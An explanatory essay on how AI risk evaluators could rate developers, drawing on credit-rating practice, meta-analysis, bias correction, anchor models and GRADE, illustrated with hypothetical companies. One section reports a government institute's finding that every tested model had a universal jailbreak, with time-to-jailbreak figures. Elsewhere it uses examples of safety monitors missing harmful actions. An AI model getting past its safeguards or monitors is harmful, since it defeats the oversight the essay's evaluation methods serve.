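Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, usually at the borrower's request and expense. They have also long issued unsolicited ratings, which the borrower neither requested nor paid for and which rest mainly on public information.

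Borrowers have complained that unsolicited credit ratings are unfairly low. One of the two main explanations is selection, meaning that weaker borrowers are less likely to ask for a rating, so the low grades are deserved. The other is that the agency pressures borrowers by marking them down to make them pay for a better grade. Ratings would also be lower if the agency graded more cautiously when it knew less. The same explanations could apply to companies that did not answer the AI Safety Index's survey.

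Poon (2003), in *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?*, examined 265 firms in 15 countries that Standard & Poor's rated between 1998 and 2000. Unsolicited ratings, which the firms had not sought, were lower, but the firms that received them were also financially weaker, and this selection could explain the difference. The exception was Japan, where unsolicited ratings were still lower after statistical controls. Poon and Chan (2010) corrected for selection and several financial ratios and still found that unsolicited ratings were lower on average. A gap that remains after these corrections is consistent with pressure, but it could also come from caution or from weaknesses that the ratios do not capture.

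Unsolicited ratings can be lower or higher than solicited ones, depending on the type of borrower. Gibert (2020), in *Solicited Versus Unsolicited Ratings*, compared S&P's ratings from 1996 to 2016 on a scale from 0 (default) to 21 (AAA). Unsolicited ratings were 2.8 points lower on average for financial firms, roughly the difference between BBB+ and BB+, but 1.15 points higher for governments. If agencies routinely punished borrowers for not paying, we would expect governments' unsolicited ratings to be lower too.

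Gibert attributes the difference to which borrowers receive unsolicited ratings. S&P and Moody's sell confidential preliminary ratings, and a borrower that dislikes the result need not go ahead. In her model, the agency also promises these clients not to publish an unsolicited rating. Weak borrowers that fear exposure can buy this protection, which leaves the stronger ones to receive unsolicited ratings. She also found that among borrowers with the same grade, those with unsolicited ratings did worse on the stock market. If the agency had unfairly marked them down, they should have done better than their grade suggested. But earlier research she cites found lower default rates among non-US banks with unsolicited ratings, which suggests their grades were too low. Selection therefore explains a good part of the gap, and in some samples all of it, but the evidence on the rest is mixed.

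The claim that rating agencies use unsolicited ratings to pressure borrowers into paying has more support in theory than in data. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2014) presents a model in which agencies can charge higher fees because unfavourable unsolicited ratings make credible their threat to punish borrowers that refuse to pay. The US Justice Department began investigating in 1996 whether Moody's was using unsolicited ratings in this way, but it dropped the case three years later without taking action.

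An AI evaluator that charges no fee may still want access to the companies it rates. If it gives a low grade to a company that refused access and raises the grade once the company cooperates, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator learned something reassuring or had used the low grade to pressure the company. EU law requires credit rating agencies to label unsolicited ratings and to state whether the borrower took part and whether the agency saw the borrower's internal documents. AI evaluators could do the same and also state which part of any change in a grade came from new evidence.

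### Refusing or withdrawing a rating

Rating agencies can also decline to give a grade. EU rules bar an agency from issuing a rating, and require it to withdraw an existing one, if the available information is too poor to make the rating credible. Like an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, this avoids presenting a guess as a finding.

The drawback is that a weak company may prefer no grade to a low one. Gibert notes that unrated bonds had grown to about a tenth of the European corporate bond market, and that people usually classed them as investment grade or close to it. Evidently many investors did not take a missing rating as a bad sign. If Birch expects a D, it can refuse to cooperate and hope that readers view its missing grade the same way.

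When an evaluator declines to rate a company, it should publish the reason. Readers learn something about Birch if it is unrated because it declined to share its monitoring logs, but not if the evaluator ran out of time. When the evaluator withdraws a grade, it should leave the old one visible with its date, since otherwise a company with a falling grade could erase its record by no longer cooperating. It also should not show a company its likely grade before the company commits to taking part, or only companies with good grades will go ahead.

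### Reporting risk and disclosure separately

A single score cannot both reward disclosure and estimate risk accurately, so the evaluator should publish a separate score for each. AI Lab Watch goes partway by scoring the sharing of risk information as its own category, but it includes that category in the overall score with a weight of 8%. xAI scores 28% for sharing information and 2% or less in every other category. About three quarters of its overall score of 3% therefore comes from sharing information, which is little evidence of how well xAI controls the risks.

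The evaluator should fix the list of practices before collecting any evidence, then ask every developer whether evidence exists on each practice and what it shows. The disclosure score is the share of practices on which the developer gives a usable answer, favorable or not. Alder then gets credit for admitting its two failures, which it would not get if the evaluator scored silence as failure. Developers can inflate this score by answering only the easy questions, so the questions that would narrow the risk estimate most should carry the most weight.

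The risk estimate should use everything the evaluator knows, including evidence that a company redacted from the report, and add no penalty for silence. As in the earlier case, both companies' models complete a harmful task 65% of the time. Alder's monitor misses 5% of successes, so Alder's risk is 3.3%. This time the evaluator has tested both models equally, but Birch still discloses nothing about its monitor. Similar monitors miss between 5% and 50%, so Birch's risk is between 3.3% and 33%. If the evaluator expects a silent company's monitor to miss 20%, its best estimate for Birch is 13%.

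| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score | 80% | 30% |
| Practices followed, full range | 60–80% | 30–100% |
| Practices followed, best estimate | 70% | 65% |
| Risk, full range | 3.3% | 3.3–33% |
| Risk, best estimate | 3.3% | 13% |
| Assumptions behind the best estimates | Follows half of the undisclosed practices | The same, and its monitor misses 20% |

The 20% may already allow for the chance that Birch is hiding a bad result. Raising the 13% further because Birch was uncooperative would count its silence twice.

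The evaluator can rank the companies on disclosure, since it knows which questions each one answered, but not on practices, because the ranges overlap. If the assumed limits for Birch's monitor are right, Birch's risk is at least as high as Alder's, and probably higher.

A follow-up question may narrow the range of a developer's possible scores even if the answer includes no test results. Suppose two of the seven practices that Birch did not disclose are tests, and Birch replies that it has never run them. Its disclosure score rises from 30% to 50% because it answered, and the most it could score for practices falls from 100% to 80%.

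## Combining evidence of unequal quality

Birch's answer to a follow-up question narrows its range only if the evaluator believes the answer. The evaluator may also have conflicting results from several tests of Birch's model, a score from the system card, a policy document and interview notes. Medical researchers face a similar problem when trials of the same drug give different results. They usually combine the results statistically, a method called meta-analysis.

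### Averaging several tests

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of the medical review network Cochrane, describe most methods of meta-analysis as variations on a weighted average. The commonest weights depend on precision:

combined result = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the result of test i, SEᵢ is its standard error (the typical size of its random error), wᵢ is its weight, and Σ is the sum over all tests. The combined result has a standard error of 1 ÷ √Σwᵢ. A test with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight.

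This version, the fixed-effect method, usually assumes that every test measures the same quantity and that only chance makes the results differ. That is hard to believe of AI tests, because their tools, prompts and budgets vary. The random-effects method assumes instead that each test has its own true result, and that these true results vary around an average with variance τ² (tau squared). The weights become:

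wᵢ = 1 ÷ (SEᵢ² + τ²)

Adding the same τ² to every test makes the weights more equal. In the table, three evaluators tested Birch's model on the same kind of harmful task, one with a large automated test and two with small tests run by specialists. A standard formula gives τ = 0.08.

| Test of Birch's model | Score | Standard error | Weight, fixed effect | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
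| Large automated test | 0.25 | 0.02 | 76% | 40% |
| First specialist test | 0.40 | 0.05 | 12% | 30% |
| Second specialist test | 0.35 | 0.05 | 12% | 30% |
| Combined score (standard error) | | | 0.28 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.05) |

Researchers call variation beyond chance heterogeneity, and often measure it with a statistic called I²:

I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²) × 100%

In this formula, s² is the typical variance in a single test's result due to chance alone. I² is 80% here, so most of the variation reflects real differences between the tests. In their rough guide for medical trials, Deeks and colleagues call anything above 75% considerable, but they warn against relying on thresholds because I² is very uncertain when there are few studies.

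A prediction interval shows how widely the true results may vary from one test to another:

prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the random-effects average, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of tests falls. With three tests, t is 4.3 and the interval runs from below zero to 0.73, which is useless for a score that cannot be negative. Deeks and colleagues encourage using the interval with about five studies or more, but an evaluator will seldom have five comparable tests of one model.

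A random-effects average is also correct only if the biases in the separate tests balance out, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely even in medicine. It is even less likely in AI testing, because weak elicitation nearly always lowers a score. If the model had too little time in the automated test, the specialists' scores are closer to the truth and both averages are too low. When results vary this much, the evaluator may do better to publish the three scores without averaging them and explain how the tests differed.

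Nor does more data remove a bias that the tests share. If n tests each have a random variance of s², and the evaluator's uncertainty about their shared bias has a variance of b², then:

variance of the average = s² ÷ n + b²

If the random error in each test (s) is 0.05 and the error common to all tests (b) is 0.08, the overall uncertainty is 0.094 with one test, 0.084 with four and 0.080 with a hundred. Adding 99 tests to the first hardly helps, because they all share the same error.

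### Correcting for a suspected bias

An evaluator who suspects a bias can leave the test out, which wastes evidence, or correct the score and admit that the correction is uncertain. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) sets out a method for such corrections. Researchers define the question they want to answer, then describe an ideal version of each study, with the same aims but none of the flaws. Internal biases are differences between the real study and the ideal one, while external biases are differences between the ideal study and the question. In a hacking test, runs that crashed would cause an internal bias, and using practice servers instead of a hospital's network would cause an external one.

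Assessors then estimate how far each bias shifted the result and how unsure they are. If they expect a shift of μ, with a standard deviation of σ, the corrected figures are:

corrected score = y − μ

corrected standard error = √(SE² + σ²)

Suppose Alder's model scores 0.45 and Birch's 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.05. The gap is 0.15, with a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.01 to 0.29, so the evidence narrowly supports the claim that Alder's model is more capable.

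The evaluator then estimates that weak elicitation lowered Birch's score by about 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Birch's corrected score is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.09. The gap shrinks to 0.05, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.26. The evidence no longer supports the ranking, but it does not show that the models are equally capable.

The evaluator should also try other plausible figures for the bias. The table gives the 95% interval for Alder's lead in nine cases.

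| Amount by which weak elicitation lowered Birch's score | Standard deviation 0 | Standard deviation 0.04 | Standard deviation 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.24 | −0.06 to 0.26 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.19 | −0.11 to 0.21 | −0.16 to 0.26 |

The ranking holds only in the top left cell, where the evaluator is certain that there was no bias. In the rest of the top row, the evaluator thinks a bias was as likely to raise Birch's score as to lower it. That uncertainty alone undoes the ranking, and a standard deviation of 0.03 would be enough.

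A finding can still hold after a correction. Turner and colleagues applied their method to eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, which stops them from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and several compared the women with others treated in earlier years. Before the correction, the injection appeared to cut the odds of developing antibodies by 72%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 83%. Afterwards the estimate was 75%, with an interval of 44% to 89%. The correction almost tripled the variance, but the evidence for the injection was still strong because the effect was so large. Alder's lead of 0.15 was much less secure even before correction.

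### Where the bias figures come from

Experiments on other models are probably the best source. An evaluator could test five models with both weak and strong elicitation. If strong elicitation raises their scores by 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the average gain is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The standard deviation is the right measure of uncertainty here, because Birch's model might resemble the one that gained 0.01 or the one that gained 0.20. The standard error of the average is less than half as large and would understate that uncertainty. When Turner and colleagues looked for similar data in medicine, they found that studies of bias reported the average effect but not how much it varied.

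If there are no such data, experts can estimate the bias. Turner and colleagues had each assessor mark a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. They did not ask for 95% ranges because people judge ranges better at moderate levels of certainty. A range of 0.02 to 0.18 gives an expected bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Ideally the assessors don't know the test results, since one who was surprised by Birch's low score might look for reasons to raise it. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) proposed ways to combine expert opinion about the trial at hand with data on past trials.

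Turner and three co-authors acted as their own assessors. A later study of flu drugs, *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, used five reviewers unconnected with the research they were correcting. An evaluator should also use independent assessors where possible, and repeat the calculation with each assessor's figures. In Turner's study of the injection, the four assessors' estimates of the reduction in odds ranged from 69% to 75%, so the choice of assessor made little difference.

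The assessors also have to decide whether a bias adds to a score or multiplies it. If a filter blocked a quarter of the answers on which Birch's model would have succeeded, they should divide the score by 0.75. That turns 0.30 into 0.40, the same as adding 0.10. But it would turn 0.60 into 0.80, whereas adding 0.10 would give only 0.70. They also have to divide the standard error by 0.75.

Giving weaker evidence less weight is simpler, but it does not correct the score. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5, and series of individual cases 0.2. The scheme assumes that the biases average zero or have already been removed. An evaluator who halved the weight of an under-elicited test of Birch's model would be less sure of the 0.30 score but would have no reason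 to raise it.

### Using an anchor model

An anchor model can provide a more direct estimate of the bias. The idea comes from indirect comparison, which Bucher and colleagues described in 1997 for treatments that no trial has compared directly. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with dietary advice. Some trials compare advice from a doctor with advice from a dietitian, and others compare advice from a nurse with advice from a dietitian. Subtracting the nurse-dietitian difference in results from the doctor-dietitian difference gives an estimate of how the doctor compares with the nurse.

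Matching the tests in advance is better, but an evaluator may discover a mismatch only after its access to Alder has ended. Suppose it tested Alder's model with full access and Birch's with limited access, and can still test a third model with each level of access.

| | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's model | 0.45 | Not tested |
| Birch's model | Not tested | 0.30 |
| Anchor model | 0.40 | 0.28 |

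The calculation is:

Alder − Birch = (Alder − anchor with full access) − (Birch − anchor with limited access)

variance of the result = variance of the first difference + variance of the second

Alder's model scores 0.05 above the anchor and Birch's scores 0.02 above it, so Alder's estimated lead is 0.03 instead of 0.15. If all four scores have independent standard errors of 0.05, the standard error of the lead is 0.10 and the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.23. The interval is wider than in a direct comparison because it includes the random errors in both of the anchor's scores. Testing the anchor on ten times as many tasks from the same pool would narrow the interval to between −0.12 and 0.18.

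This works only if the two sets of tests are alike in everything else that affects the result, which Chaimani and colleagues call transitivity. In their example, transitivity may fail if patients see the dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other. For AI models, the main requirement is that limited access lowers the anchor's score and Birch's by the same amount. The anchor's score fell by 0.12, but Birch's might have fallen by 0.25 if its model is newer and makes better use of extra time. Birch would then have scored 0.55 with full access, above Alder's 0.45, and the ranking based on the anchor would have been wrong.

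An anchor can also mislead if the test is too easy or too hard for it. Scores of 99% with full access and 98% with limited access do not show that access makes little difference, because both scores are near the maximum. An anchor without a filter cannot be used to work out how much a filter lowered Birch's score, and an anchor that its developer updated between the two tests is no longer the same model.

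The scale matters too, particularly for low scores. If Birch's model had scored 0.05, adding the anchor's loss of 0.12 would give 0.17. But the anchor's odds of success were 1.7 times higher with full access, and multiplying Birch's odds by 1.7 would give a score of only 0.08. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing which company it favours.

Chaimani and colleagues add that treatments should be missing from each trial for reasons unrelated to their effects. This requirement is a serious problem when companies control access. If Birch refused full access because its staff had found that the model behaved much worse under thorough testing, the anchor's loss would be a poor guide to Birch's.

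The evaluator can check the correction with a second anchor. If it loses 0.11, the correction looks reasonably stable, but if it loses 0.25, access affects models differently and the evaluator should not rely on either figure. Anchors similar to Birch's model in age and ability are the most useful. If both companies' models completed any tasks under the same conditions, the evaluator can also check the method by comparing the direct result on those tasks with the one obtained through the anchor.

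### How Epoch's index links different tests

Epoch AI's index uses the same idea on a much larger scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the original version, which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so many models had few tests in common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula in current use:

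expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its score on the index), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and e is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same difference in capability can look more than twice as large on one benchmark as on another.

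Suppose Alder's model has taken only Test 1 and scored 73%, and Birch's has taken only Test 2 and scored 50%. Cedar's model has taken both, scoring 62% on Test 1 and 38% on Test 2. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, Cedar's scores imply that Test 2 is 10 points harder. Birch's 50% on Test 2 then represents the same capability as Alder's 73% on Test 1. In practice, Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, from many overlapping models. It requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

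Epoch also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models, which Epoch calls anchor models, only set the units of the scale. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, as Cedar's model does here.

One company's conduct can therefore affect a comparison between two others. If Cedar had trained its model specifically for Test 1 and raised its score there from 62% to 73%, Test 2 would appear to be 15 points harder instead of 10, and Birch would seem to lead Alder by 5 points. With hundreds of scores, a single distortion matters much less but still has some effect. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only their best scores. Epoch reduces the problem of selective publication by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report low scores as well as high ones.

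The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. A developer that specialises in coding will therefore look better if most of its available scores come from coding tests. As Fithian notes, combining many benchmarks also makes the result harder to interpret than a time horizon.

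The test conditions also vary. Epoch used consistent settings in its own evaluations, but many outside scores did not come from consistent settings. When a model had scores from several settings, the original version used the highest. This could favor models that more people had tested, much as a model benefits when an evaluator tries twenty prompts and keeps the best result.

Other researchers have used similar methods. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures quality-adjusted prices for AI services, first fits ten well-covered benchmarks that link older and newer models, so that sparse results on recent benchmarks cannot distort the scale. *Messier* (2026) applied a simpler formula to separate results on individual tasks and obtained an order similar to Epoch's for 74 models, so Epoch's order is less likely to depend on its exact choice of benchmarks. But *Messier* compared only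 the order, so it does not confirm the size of any gap between models, and a bias common to most benchmarks would affect both orders.

### Rating documents and interviews

A policy document or an interview has no standard error, so the evaluator cannot use it in any of these formulas. Medical reviewers face this problem when they judge a body of evidence as a whole, and many use a system called GRADE. In GRADE, certainty means how sure one can be that an estimate is close to the truth, which depends on more than the width of a statistical interval.

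Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients usually starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating. An AI evaluator could adapt them like this:

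| Reason to lower certainty | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The managers interviewed are responsible for the safeguard |
| Inconsistency | Two teams describe the same procedure differently |
| Indirectness | The documents describe last year's monitor |
| Imprecision | The evaluator saw three incidents |
| Publication bias | The company chose which incidents to disclose |

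According to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a serious concern lowers the certainty rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two. Several minor concerns can together lower it by one level. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

Suppose Alder and Birch both state that no employee can switch off the company's monitor unnoticed. At Alder, the evaluator tried to switch it off 40 times and the company noticed every attempt, but the trial covered only one division. The evaluator might rate this evidence high at first, then lower it to moderate for indirectness. Birch sent a written answer from the manager in charge of the monitor, which the evaluator might rate low at first, then lower to very low for risk of bias. The claim that the two monitors are equally secure can be no more certain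 than the evidence on Birch, so its rating is also very low. The rating covers only the evidence, so Birch's monitor may still be as good as Alder's.

Medical researchers have decades of evidence on how different types of study go wrong, but nobody has comparable evidence on AI companies' policy documents. The starting levels in this example are therefore judgements. Cochrane recommends that two people rate the evidence independently and then agree on any reductions. An AI evaluator should do the same and publish the reason for each reduction so that readers can disagree with it.

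### Asking experts for numbers

Sometimes the evaluator needs a number as well as a rating, such as the share of harmful successes that Birch's monitor misses. Structured expert judgement can provide one without letting the most confident person decide. In Turner and colleagues' procedure, one assessor fills in a checklist of possible problems, and all the assessors read the evidence and discuss it. Each assessor then gives a range independently, and the researchers combine the ranges by taking medians. The researchers also point out extreme disagreements, in case somebody has made a mistake.

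For Birch's monitor, four experts might answer as follows:

| | Range for the miss rate | Midpoint | Implied risk at Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5–15% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Second expert | 10–20% | 15% | 10% |
| Third expert | 10–30% | 20% | 13% |
| Fourth expert | 30–60% | 45% | 29% |

The last column multiplies each midpoint by the 65% of harmful tasks that Birch's model completes. The median miss rate is 17.5%, which implies a risk of about 11%. The mean is 22.5%, and most of the difference comes from the fourth expert. The median is a good choice if that expert misunderstood the question, but not if they had seen a similar monitor fail. Turner and colleagues recommend reporting genuine disagreements instead of averaging them. All four central estimates put Birch's risk above the 3.3% measured at Alder, so the disagreement here affects only the size of the gap.

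Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they all relied on the same source. Four people who have read only Birch's system card will probably repeat its errors. The evaluator can test the experts' judgement by asking them a few questions whose answers it already knows, such as the miss rates of monitors it has examined at other companies.

### Counting each claim once

An evaluator may see the same claim from a developer in several places. Birch might state in its system card that its monitor misses 10% of attacks, repeat the figure in a survey and tell a journalist, and one of its engineers might mention it in an interview. If an outside test finds a miss rate of 30%, a simple average of the five figures is 14%. But there are only two pieces of evidence, Birch's own measurement and the outside test, and their average is 20%. The evaluator might reasonably give the outside test more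 weight than Birch's measurement, but it has no reason to give Birch's measurement four times the weight of the test.

In a similar case, Turner and colleagues found three studies that had compared different groups of treated women with the same group of untreated women. They kept the first study and left out the other two. Ho and colleagues describe the same risk of counting evidence twice for benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two roughly doubles the weight of its questions in the original version of Epoch's method, without adding any data.

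Sources are often related without being identical. If n sources are equally precise and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

equivalent number of independent sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. An evaluator will rarely know the correlation, but it can trace each figure to whoever first measured it and keep one entry per measurement. Two employees who both rely on the same internal dashboard count as one source for the miss rate, though they may be separate sources on whether staff take the alerts seriously.

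### What researchers have not settled

These methods work best when all the sources measure the same quantity, but a risk assessment has to combine sources that measure different quantities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists test results, data on how people use models, incident reports, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. It treats combining these sources systematically as an open problem.

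Each source has gaps that the others may not fill. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is little guidance on how to estimate risk from test results. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the events that attracted the most attention. Companies disclose little about how people use their models. An evaluator might therefore have good usage data on Alder and none on Birch, with no accepted way to adjust for the difference.

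One approach, by Murray and colleagues, breaks a harmful scenario into steps and estimates each one separately. It starts from what attackers can do without AI, uses benchmark results to help estimate how much a model changes each step, and combines the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The approach makes assumptions visible, but errors in the individual estimates compound. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of eight if they are all in the same direction. Ziosi and colleagues regard such interdependencies as one of the main unsolved problems.

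It is also unclear how to present the result. A single figure is easy to compare across companies, but it can suggest more precision than the evidence allows and hide the different ways a harm could come about. Experts may have to supply the numbers for rare and severe harms, because there is little or no history of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored when expert estimates are appropriate for frontier AI. An evaluator that measures a step at Alder and asks experts to estimate it at Birch therefore has little evidence of how often such experts are right.

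## Choosing between ranks, bands and no comparison

After combining its evidence, an evaluator has to decide how to present the result. It can rank the developers, sort them into bands, compare only two of them, report on each one separately, leave out their names, or describe only the industry as a whole. Ranking requires far more evidence than it appears to, while some of the other forms require much less.

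### What each form needs

| Form | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered rank | Cedar is riskiest, then Birch, then Alder | Comparable evidence on every developer, and gaps between neighbours that exceed the uncertainty |
| Risk band | Cedar's risk is high and Alder's is moderate | Bands defined in advance, and a range for each developer that fits inside one band |
| Pairwise statement | Cedar's model gives attackers more help than Alder's | Comparable evidence on those two |
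| Separate findings | Alder's monitor missed 5% of staged attacks | Good evidence on one company |
| Anonymised results | One model's safeguards took ten times as long to defeat as another's | The same as for the named version, and enough developers that readers cannot guess the names |
| Industry finding | Every model tested had a weakness | Evidence on every model for "every", but on only one for "at least one" |

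A ranking of nine companies, the number in the AI Safety Index, orders 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). If all nine were equally safe, and the evaluator compared each pair with a method that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time, the evaluator would find 1.8 false differences on average. An evaluator that compared only one pair, chosen in advance, would have a 5% chance of finding a false difference.

Bands are useful when the evidence can't support small differences between developers, but a developer near the edge of a band can easily land in the wrong one. Suppose a band runs from 10% to 20% and the evaluator's estimates have a standard error of 2 points. A developer whose true risk is 15% will almost always land in the right band, but one at 19% will land in the next band up about 31% of the time.

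Removing the names from a comparison does not strengthen it. If the evaluator tested one model harder than the other, "Model A is riskier than Model B" is as wrong as the same sentence with names, and readers are less likely to notice the error. A report can avoid the comparison by stating a finding about the industry as a whole, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did.

### An anonymised report from the UK institute

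The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems but does not name the models or companies in its results. The institute wanted to illustrate trends, not compare developers, and it warns readers not to over-interpret small differences.

Some of the differences are large, however. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took them 30 minutes with a recent model from "Provider 1" and roughly ten times as long with a recent model from "Provider 2".

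A determined reader could try to guess some of the names. Many of the charts give release dates, and one shows scores for models from six unnamed providers on GPQA, a public science test whose results developers often publish. The institute also mentions safeguards built by OpenAI and Anthropic just before it describes "Model B", which took over seven hours to jailbreak, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. A reader might guess from this who made Model B, but the report does not confirm it. Readers also cannot build up a profile of any one developer, because "Model A" appears in results on safeguards, self-replication and persuasion with no indication that it is the same model each time.

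The AI Security Institute does name models elsewhere. In 2026 it described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had until then mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, so the companies able to fix a weakness may have known more than the public did.

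The tenfold gap between providers would be weak evidence if each figure came from a single search. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak and the search times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. One search will then take at least ten times as long as the other in 18% of cases. A gap of at least fortyfold, like the one between Models A and B, would occur in only 5%. Luck is also a less likely explanation for that gap because a publicly known weakness was enough to jailbreak Model A, whereas Model B required a complex new attack.

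The institute's broadest finding is that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak. This holds even if its experts spent more time on some systems than others, because a successful attack proves the weakness however long it took.

### What a letter grade claims

Credit ratings are the best-known use of bands. A grade such as A or BBB indicates how likely a borrower is to default, and rating agencies have encouraged investors to compare grades across very different kinds of debt. The president of S&P told the US House of Representatives in 2011 that the agency had always had "one scale".

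*Credit ratings across asset classes*, by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, tested whether equal grades carried equal risk. The journal Review of Finance summarises the results, which use Moody's data. The table covers bonds rated A between 1980 and 2010, except for the last column, which shows how well the full range of grades ranked bonds of each type by default risk. Higher figures in that column are better.

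| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal | 0% | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0% | 0.36 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Structured finance bonds are claims on pools of loans, such as mortgages. Those rated A defaulted 53 times as often as corporate bonds with the same grade. The 2008 financial crisis widened the differences but did not create them, and later rating changes still differed between types after the researchers allowed for when each bond was issued, its size and its maturity. (The municipal figure comes from a sample, so a few such bonds may have defaulted.)

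An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake. If a B for cyberattacks means a 1% yearly chance of serious harm and a B for sabotage by the model means 10%, a reader who treats the two grades as equal will be wrong by a factor of ten. The U.S. Code has addressed this problem for credit ratings since 2010 by directing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make agencies define each symbol and apply it consistently to every type of security for which they use it. An agency may use separate sets of symbols for different types of security. The SEC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), also requires a definition of every notch within a grade.

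Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund expect requirements for comparable performance to be hard to put into practice. An AI evaluator would do better to use separate symbols for separate harms until it can show that the symbols mean the same thing.

### Fees from the companies being graded

Credit rating agencies appear to be biased toward the types of debt for which borrowers pay them higher fees. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured finance as from rating corporate bonds, and structured finance received the most generous grades. The study found the least bias in municipal and sovereign bonds, which are particularly opaque, so opacity doesn't seem to explain the generous grades. The researchers also attribute part of the pattern to differences in the underlying risks.

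Regulation has not removed the pressure. In a staff report on rating agencies, the SEC (2025) describes a senior employee at one agency who took part in both selling and deciding ratings, which the rules prohibit. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence an analyst. Staff had earlier found that another agency's performance measures for analysts rewarded speed regardless of quality.

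Private grades are even harder for outsiders to check. A news article reproduced in a document on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes a study by US insurance regulators of confidential ratings. In the study, smaller agencies' grades were notably higher on average than the regulators' own scores, but one of those agencies, Kroll, dismissed the research as statistically unsound.

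An American rule bars a rating agency from rating a client that supplies 10% or more of its yearly revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that the SEC refused one agency a temporary exemption in March. Under the same rule, an AI evaluator funded entirely by fees from the developers it graded would need at least eleven paying developers. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay, in which case the evaluator would need other income, such as donations or government grants.

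### No record of defaults

Unlike any grade for AI risk, credit grades can be checked against what happened later. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) counts 130 companies that had a rating at the start of 2024 and defaulted during the year. Of these, 97 began the year in the lowest category, CCC/C. S&P Global also publishes a Gini ratio, which is high when defaults are concentrated among the borrowers with the worst grades. For American companies it was 86.2% in 2024, above the average of 80.7% since 1981.

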